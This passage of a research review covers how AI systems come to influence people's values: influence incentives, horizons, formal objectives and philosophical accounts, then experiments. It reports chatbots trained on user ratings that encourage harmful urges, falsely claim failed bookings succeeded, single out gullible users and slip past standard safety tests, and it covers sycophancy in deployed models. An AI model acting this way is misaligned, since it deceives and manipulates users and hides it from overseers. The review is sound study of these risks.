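| 1 | – | 1 | No, there isn't time to change the person |
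| 5 | 4 | 5 | No, it hasn't yet repaid its cost |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Yes |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | No, its later costs now outweigh the gain |

A designer who knew these numbers could choose a horizon of 5 or less, or of 16 or more. But a real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds, so a horizon that rules out one kind of influence may make another worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon but no even one, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

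### Clickbait

Maximising reward over a short horizon can do harm. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards.

In an invented example, a trusting user rates ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After clickbait, she rates the next item at 1, whatever it is, and an ordinary article restores her trust. A system that maximises only her next rating shows her clickbait. A system that maximises the total over two steps shows news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9.

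Whether she sees the clickbait then depends on what "a horizon of two" means. If the interaction ends after two steps, she sees it at the second step, because disappointing her then doesn't reduce any later reward. If the system makes a new two-step plan before every item, it only carries out the first step of each plan, which is always news, so she never sees clickbait.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to build a habit in its users, which takes many steps and may keep them watching for months. Carroll and colleagues describe this tradeoff as hypothetical and say it remains an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies. Chatbots can also influence people within a single step. RLHF usually rewards one response at a time, and flattery can win approval immediately.

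### Short-sighted systems that act as if they look ahead

A designer who decides that a short horizon is safer still has to make sure the system has one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will receive later. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting more accurately, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

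An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. A present incentive is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A recommender that learns from one click at a time may never learn how its recommendations affect who comes back next week, so its incentive to drive people away stays hidden. Changing the training method can reveal that incentive even if the system is scored in the same way.

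They tested this with a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the agent's present reward but subtracts 1 from its next reward, so always defecting earns −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its later situation, which is also how the system gains from influencing Bob.

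With standard training and γ set to 0, agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Agents that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards at the time of comparison, so the method copied them more often. A company that tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most active users would select in a similar way.

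Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last choice, it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating twice in a row (0) and defecting twice in a row (−0.5). It therefore credited its current choice with some of the effect of its previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the site was soon left with a single type of user. Among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy, however, the method caused less change than ordinary training did. They built the simulation so that seeing an article always increased interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that a training method can increase such changes, but not how easily real readers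 change.

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that any change a learner makes benefits a different one. This removed most of the cooperation in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

Carroll and colleagues later showed that ordinary retraining can have the same effect as a long horizon. Suppose a recommender predicts how much longer a user will watch in that session if shown each video, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. It chooses one video at a time, but the prediction depends on everything it will show afterwards. The developers retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions, and repeat. Each round improves the policy a little, as in a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender eventually learns the policy that maximises watch time over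 the whole session.

YouTube was optimising session watch time in 2016, so this kind of objective is realistic. The proof assumes good predictions and users whose behaviour follows stable rules. It also leaves out the filtering and reordering that real recommenders do. Nobody has measured how much these differences weaken the effect. Until someone does, it is safer to judge a recommender's horizon by the longest-term measure it optimises than by how many items it chooses at once.

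### Are the framework's assumptions reasonable?

All these calculations assume that we know every reward function the person could have and how each action would change her. Carroll and colleagues sketch how researchers might learn this by inferring reward functions from many people in each cognitive state, then recording how people move between states. This would work only if researchers can observe the cognitive states, people in the same state change in the same way, and the data cover every state that matters. These conditions are demanding, since even a single, fixed reward function is hard to identify from behaviour.

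Carroll and colleagues reply that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because Bob's two sets of values still disagree even when we know everything about both. This is a good defence of the claim that such conflicts exist, but it doesn't show whether a particular assistant has an incentive to change Alice. That depends on payoffs and probabilities that nobody has measured.

The model also defines change broadly. In practice, the researchers treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at that time. If the method can't separate beliefs from values, telling Alice her true blood test results counts as influencing her reward function. The researchers would prefer to model beliefs separately but expect this to be difficult.

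"Doing nothing" is also often hard to define. The personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inaction policy because a site that ranked articles by users' votes would show it by default, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* goes further, arguing that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral.

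Whether a system counts as influencing someone at all can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose Alice has a 40% chance of caring less about her diet by next year if she keeps her assistant. The chance would also have been 40% if she had never had one. But she has come to rely on its reminders, so the chance would be 70% if it went silent today. The assistant therefore has no influence on whether she changes if the baseline is never having had one, but it lowers the chance by 30 percentage points if the baseline is the assistant going silent now.

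Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still find it useful for theory. They advise more caution about influence wherever no clear baseline exists. The designer of an assistant that someone uses every day would at least have to say which baseline applies before claiming that the assistant doesn't change that person's values.

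## Which of a person's past, present and future values should count?

Even if Alice's assistant could predict exactly how its actions would change her values, it would still need a way to choose between her values today and her values next year when they conflict. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. They differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions is used to score each step.

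In an invented example, Alice cares a lot about her health. If the assistant leaves her alone for three months, she eats healthily and her values stay the same. If it soothes her worries and orders her fries, she no longer cares about her health from the second month on. Alice rates a month of each diet as follows, depending on whether she still cares about her health.

| | A month of healthy meals | A month of fries |
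|---|---|---|
| Careful Alice | 6 | −4 |
| Carefree Alice | 3 | 12 |

The eight objectives then give these scores.

| Objective | What the system counts | Leave her alone | Soothe her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each month, rated by the Alice living through it | 18 | 20 |
| Final reward | Every month, rated by the Alice at the end | 18 | 36 |
| Initial reward | Every month, rated by the Alice at the start | 18 | −12 |
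| Natural-shift reward | Each month, rated by Alice as she would be by then if left alone | 18 | −12 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that don't affect how her values develop | 18 | not allowed |
| Myopic reward | Only the present month, rated by the present Alice | 6 | −4 |
| Privileged reward | Every month, rated by one chosen Alice | 18 (careful) or 9 (carefree) | −12 (careful) or 36 (carefree) |
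| Pareto rule | A separate total for each possible Alice, none of which may be lower than under inaction | 18 and 9 | −12 and 36, so not allowed |

### Judging in the moment or in hindsight

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it. Bob's example counts against this, because the system increased its reward by turning him into someone who rated conspiracy theories highly.

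Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand what they want better afterwards. But it ignores all of the person's earlier values, so it gives a system even more reason to change them. Under final reward, a system benefits from influencing Bob after one step instead of three. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people usually compare a chatbot's answers after reading them. They can then prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information.

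### Lock-in and the would-be poet

Initial reward seems to solve this problem, because a system that ignores a person's future values appears to have no reason to change them. One danger, however, is individual lock-in, in which a system holds someone to values they would otherwise have left behind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It goes on encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot on his latest wishes may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

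They also give an example based on Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. A robot helps a player who at first enjoys carrying plates but not onions, and who comes to like whichever task he does. A robot that served his initial preferences would stop him from ever picking up an onion, even when carrying one would raise the team's score. A robot that maximised real-time reward might instead block the plates until he gave in and carried onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy.

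Serving a person's initial values can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks whether a wish he had when young still gives him a reason to act once he has lost it. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10.

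By Derek's initial values, every step he spends as a poet is a success. An assistant that serves those values therefore makes him a poet, which changes what he wants, and then keeps him writing until the interaction ends. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can construct examples in which the later unhappiness is arbitrarily large. They consider this outcome undesirable, though some people knowingly choose a hard life for the sake of their work.

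Other objectives also fail here. Derek would keep his ambition if left alone, so natural-shift reward also makes him a poet. Myopic reward does the same, because the ambitious Derek judges the next step. Under final reward, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that he longs to be a poet again and approves of the whole period. Real-time reward leaves him alone, because it counts his unhappiness as a poet.

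### Attempts to avoid influence

Natural-shift reward is meant to prevent lock-in by letting the standards change as the person would have changed anyway. Suppose Alice, left to herself, has a 30% chance of being carefree by next year. The assistant would then weight the careful Alice's ratings of next year's meals at 70% and the carefree Alice's at 30%, so a month of healthy meals would score 5.1 and a month of fries 0.8. The drawback is that the assistant takes her natural development as its standard, even if she would like help to do better.

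Constrained real-time reward prevents the soothing, but it would also prevent tutors and therapists from doing their jobs. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy it recommends. Applied strictly, it would even stop the assistant from giving Alice a blood test result she wouldn't otherwise have seen, since that counts as influence.

Myopic reward prevents the assistant from soothing Alice, because doing so scores badly in the first month. It doesn't prevent clickbait or flattery, which are rewarded immediately. If Alice has already become carefree, fries score 12 against 3, so a myopic assistant keeps ordering them.

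With privileged reward, the outcome depends on whose values the designer chooses. Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), would use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can reach that state and report what they want. Choosing the right values also doesn't prevent the assistant from influencing the person. If the designer chooses the ambitious Derek's values, the assistant still turns him into an unhappy poet.

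### Why the Pareto rule often permits only inaction

Carroll and colleagues propose the Pareto rule themselves. A policy passes if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

total reward judged by θ under the policy ≥ total reward judged by θ under inaction

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be replaced by another passing policy that is better for one version of the person and no worse for the others. Ratings from different versions don't need to be on the same scale, because each version compares policies only by its own standards.

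The rule rejects any policy that even one version of the person rates below inaction. The careful Alice rates the soothing at −12 and being left alone at 18, so the rule rejects the soothing however much the carefree Alice would enjoy it. In Bob's case, each step of conspiracy theories loses 110 points by his original standards, so even one step fails. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself, and it is the only policy that passes when the possible versions of a person disagree enough.

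Versions of Alice who never come to exist also have a veto, so a more persuasive assistant has more possible versions to satisfy. Suppose the assistant finds a recipe that both the careful and the carefree Alice would prefer to her usual salad. Using it passes the test. But if the assistant could also persuade Alice that cooking is a waste of time, the version of her who believes this might object to the recipe, even if the assistant never tries to persuade her.

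The rule allows influence when every version of the person agrees that inaction is worse. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may then talk Taylor into either career, but the rule doesn't determine which.

It can also permit influence that makes someone less happy. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but aims for two, and he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. Every version of him considers two units better than one, so the scare is allowed. Yet his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, because he worries more and still misses his target. The extra anxiety doesn't count against the policy, because each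 version of him has a fixed level of anxiety and compares only the amounts of water.

If no action passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. They also doubt that a better formula would be enough. If it is right to nudge Diana to exercise but wrong to influence Bob, whose payoffs are the same, any rule based only on the structure of the problem must get one of them wrong. Designers could describe the two cases in more detail, but they would first have to decide which details matter.

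### Weighing the selves against each other

To decide whether to take an umbrella, a person only needs to know how likely rain is and how much she minds getting wet. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew contrasts this with deciding whether to become a parent, which may change what she values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects three solutions to this problem: that a person's utilities never really change, that she can rank her possible utility functions with a higher-order one, and that one of them is the true one. The last resembles privileged reward.

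Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves:

worth of an outcome = sum over selves of (weight of the self × how much that self values the outcome)

She then uses her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is, and chooses the option with the highest expected worth.

Suppose the present Alice has weight w and the future Alice has the rest. If the assistant leaves her alone, both are careful and the result is worth 18. If it soothes her, the result is worth

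−12w + 36(1 − w) = 36 − 48w

which is more than 18 only if w is below 0.375. With equal weights, the assistant should leave her alone. This allows for compromise, which the Pareto rule doesn't, but somebody has to choose the weights, and both Alices have to use the same scale.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that weights can be cleanly separated from ratings, since Alice's present ratings may already reflect how much she cares about being content later. They also note that reassessing the weights at every decision could make plans inconsistent. For example, the assistant might plan to give Alice one relaxed month before resuming her diet. By the end of the month, Alice's present self is the carefree one, so the new weights may favour more fries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that dividing someone into selves at different times ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

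Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers when governments may steer people's choices. Thaler and Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off by their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein worried that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values, as the carefree Alice would approve of the soothing. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, in which people must judge the nudge beneficial both beforehand and afterwards. The soothing fails this test if Alice objects to it beforehand. The Pareto rule extends this idea to long sequences of actions.

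### Trying to care about something new

Requiring approval in advance is a problem for changes whose point a person can't yet fully see. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work towards caring about something new. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student doesn't love classical music yet, but suspects that she is missing something. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a value the student only partly grasps and expects to understand better later. (Carroll and colleagues list Callard among those who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self, but she defends aspiration as rational.)

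If Alice asked for refusals because she is trying to become someone who enjoys looking after herself, ordering fries at eleven is a lapse from a goal she still has, so the assistant has a reason to keep refusing. The soothing doesn't serve an aspiration of this kind, because Alice was never trying to become carefree.

The account is harder to apply when Alice has fallen under someone else's influence. Someone following an online guru into an extreme diet may also feel that she is just beginning to see its value. She may later be as grateful as the music student, so later approval can't distinguish the two cases. A DR-MDP also doesn't represent aspiration directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that its reward functions can't explicitly rate a change from one reward function to another, and suggest adding this ability.

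### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann looks at how a change in values comes about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. In a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes, as in manipulation, nor prevent legitimate ones, as in lock-in.

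On her account, a change is illegitimate when it damages a person's ability to intervene in how their values change. Suppose the assistant soothes Alice without telling her. She doesn't know what is happening, so she can't question it or stop it. Now suppose it says that her worries seem to be making her miserable, and asks whether she would like it to stop mentioning her health. She thinks about this for a week and agrees. She could end up with the same values in both cases, but only the secret soothing bypasses her judgement. Ratings of healthy meals and fries wouldn't be enough to reveal the difference.

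Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle every case. Alice's request to be refused fries is difficult because she freely made it in order to limit what she could freely choose later. If the assistant refuses her order, it restricts her choice now, but if it gives in, it takes away her earlier self's means of shaping her own future.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They would align each AI system with the norms that suit its role, and a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant

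- doesn't presume to be certain of what a person wants
- recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed one without deciding for her
- respects her underlying values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating her
- respects other people's values too, and may refuse to help harm them.

In their view, RLHF already works a little like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their judgements are evidence of norms for a chatbot more than of what the raters want for themselves.

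How an AI system should respond when Alice orders fries depends on its role. A restaurant's ordering system should probably take the order, because nobody asked it to look after her diet. Her personal assistant agreed to help with her health, so it should at least mention her earlier request and ask whether anything has changed. If she says she has thought it over, it should accept that. If she says she is starving and doesn't want to discuss it, the norms conflict, because respecting her autonomy means placing an order that respect for her values favours refusing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to resolve such conflicts, and think society has to decide collectively what a good assistant does.

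### Governing how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran criticise the Pareto rule because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They think AI systems will inevitably influence people, so designers should govern that influence. In their framework, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. The table applies these constraints to an assistant that soothes Alice gradually.

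| Constraint | What it requires | Does the soothing violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between short-term wants, goals, identity and values | Not in the end, because her values no longer conflict with her wish for fries |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret, judged by her preferences at the end | No, because she is content |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to where a baseline policy would have left them | Yes, if the change exceeds the limit |
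| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that affect her preferences | Only if the assistant misleads her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More care to keep her options open when her aims are unclear | Perhaps, if she couldn't easily go back |

Two of the constraints do little to stop the soothing, because changing Alice's values can remove both her inner conflict and her regret. If the assistant tells her nothing false, bounded influence is the main constraint left. Suppose researchers could measure her concern for health on a scale from 0 to 1, and the soothing moved it 0.02 further from the baseline each month. Kanwal and Tran add up these gaps over time (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 and so on). The assistant would exceed a total budget of 1 in the tenth month, but with a budget of 2 it could continue for more than a year.

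They leave the budget and the baseline for others to choose. For an educational system, they suggest that a human tutor might serve as the baseline. They also admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when the person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. If Alice were addicted to painkillers, keeping her close to her existing path would do little to protect her.

### Does "legitimate" bring the judgement back?

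The DR-MDP replaces vague complaints about manipulation with definitions that anyone can check. A critic could object that words such as "legitimate" and "good assistant" still depend on the moral judgement that the mathematics seemed to avoid. Pettigrew's weights and Kanwal and Tran's limits also depend on moral judgement, but express it as numbers.

Carroll and colleagues would largely agree, but they don't think any formalism could have avoided it. Each of their eight objectives already favours some versions of a person over others. Assuming that preferences never change is also a choice, though a less visible one. They compare this to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that an algorithm will treat groups fairly if it has no data about who belongs to which. The calculations are still useful because they show what a judgement implies. In Alice's case, anyone who favours the soothing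 under Pettigrew's rule has to give her present values less than 37.5% of the weight.

Ammann replies that her argument only requires a real difference between legitimate and illegitimate change, even if people disagree about where the line is. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Procedures are often easier to check than results. People who disagree about how much Alice should care about her health could still agree on whether the assistant told her the truth and whether she could have stopped it. This seems the most promising reply, but someone still has to decide which features of a procedure matter.

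Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values change, even without a theory of whose values count. Alice and her assistant could settle part of the matter just as practically. After lunch one day, they might agree that she can cancel her request at any time, but that the cancellation takes effect the next morning. This would protect her when she is only hungry, and she would have to wait only one night if she had really changed her mind. The careful and the carefree Alice could both accept that, though they might not agree to a delay of a month.

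## What have experiments with AI systems and people found?

Whether a real assistant would try to soothe Alice out of her concern for her health depends on whether three separate claims are true. The first is that training rewards a system for influencing its users, and that the system discovers how. The second is that AI systems can influence real people. The third is that this influence changes what people care about. An assistant could cheer Alice up for an evening, or convince her that fries are harmless, without changing her values. Researchers have tested the first claim mostly on simulated users and the second on real ones. They have paid much less attention to the third.

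### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot in four situations, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and gave the chatbot a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and began another round.

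| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | Say that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because the user then enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
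| A user asks a political question that reveals their own view | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of it outside politics, where it already tended to agree with people. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users independent-minded and only a few gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged their urges and gave everyone else sensible advice.

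An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate honest advice at 1 and encouragement at −1, and the other two do the opposite. Giving everyone honest advice scores 98 − 2 = 96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers scores 100. The gain is small, but the ratings include no penalty for treating the groups differently.

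The safeguards worked poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it made the models look safer on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. But with this filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying about completed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because the tests didn't contain the details that triggered the harmful behaviour.

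This is good evidence that training on ratings can reward manipulation and that a simple training method can find it, but weaker evidence that chatbots will learn to change people. The therapy users already had their urges, so the chatbot only had to go along with them. The smoking example is closer to the soothing of Alice, because the chatbot gained by first changing what the user did, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, where the theory of influence incentives predicts more manipulation, but the training was too unstable to show a significant increase.

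### Learning to steer a partner from recorded games

A system may not need to experiment on people to learn how to influence them. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a computer player only on recordings of pairs of people playing a version of the kitchen game Overcooked, then paired it with ten people.

In one task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The computer player learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner, who then dropped an onion and plated the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but some players had left a plate on a counter by mistake, and others had picked up a nearby plate. The training method combined these two behaviours.

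In another task, tomato soup earned double, and the computer player learned to block its partner's way to the onions. It stopped once the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. To check that the higher scores came from influencing the partner, the researchers also paired the computer player with a program that always fetched onions. With that partner, it scored no higher than the players they had trained by other methods.

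A system can therefore learn to influence real people from a fairly small set of recordings, here 20 to 25 long games for each experiment. The partners changed their strategy within a game lasting 400 steps, which doesn't require a change in their values. A person can switch from onions to tomatoes just because somebody is standing in front of the onions.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

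The best-known case outside a laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with people too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

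OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had no test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

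The episode suggests that real users' ratings can push a commercial model in the direction that Williams and colleagues saw in simulation. OpenAI also used users' approval both as part of the reward and as a reason to release the updated model. But it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its account also doesn't show whether the flattery changed anyone who received it.

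### Can AI systems change people's minds?

Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments on opinions and beliefs as evidence that AI can influence its users. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

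In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and gender. The researchers measured agreement immediately after a short debate.

The third experiment followed people for longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot talk with about 2,200 people and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

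The last result is roughly the story of Bob in reverse, and it shows that a brief conversation can have a lasting effect. But the chatbot mainly supplied factual evidence. Someone who stops believing that the government faked the moon landing may care about honest government just as much as before. Opinions about social media or a debate topic mix facts with values, and a single rating of agreement can't separate them.

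### What a flattering conversation does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who gave advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. The models took that person's side 51% of the time.

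Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effect of sycophantic replies. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, those with a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment with written replies, telling people that a reply came from an AI system instead of a person did not significantly change these effects.

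Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality. In the same preprint, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to bring up their point of view, which suggests a mechanism.

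These results show a change in judgement more clearly than a change in values, because a participant who has decided that she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, however much she values the friendship. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologised. The experiment also compared a chatbot that affirmed people with one that didn't, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the first chatbot's flattery and how much from the second's criticism.

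Other studies confirm that training on immediate approval would tend to favour agreeable systems. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When they had to choose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

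### Weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned participants either to discuss personal problems every other day with one of these three kinds of chatbot or to use no chatbot.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their social life (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how open they were to being wrong.

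The researchers think the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged the company of others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This resembles the learning experiments in which people judged each option against the others around it. If this explanation is right, Alice could enjoy her friends' company less without valuing friendship any less.

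### Wanting more and liking less

In another trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot acted like the user's friend. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

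At first, people found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, other signs of attachment were stronger with the warm versions:

- Users were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100 on average.
- They also had a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points.

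About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a separation between wanting and liking. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The most appealing version was only moderately warm, and the warmest put some people off. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

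The stronger wish for AI companionship looks more like a change in preference than anything found in the single-conversation studies. In a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, the warm versions had no detectable effect on this wish a month later. A developer who relied on ratings from the first conversation to train a warm chatbot would overestimate how much people will like it a month later.

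The results of the two trials differ on one point. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, whichever version they used, whereas participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic and neutral groups felt slightly more understood. The trials used different chatbots and questions, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

### Choosing whom to confide in

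*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI for emotional support makes people choose it again. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. In the main analysis of 944 people, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. The conversation shifted people's preferences towards the type of partner they were assigned, whichever type they had initially preferred.

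In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT about randomly assigned topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI, a human or both.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
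| Anything they liked | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Since topics were assigned at random, personal conversations probably caused most of the shift in the first row. But people may have changed their choice because of what they learned, while still wanting the same support, like Alice ordering fries after a reassuring blood test. After the five-minute conversations, those who had originally wanted a human rated the AI's emotional support as highly as those who had wanted AI expected it to be. Shi and colleagues also asked people what they would do, but didn't track whom they actually turned to.

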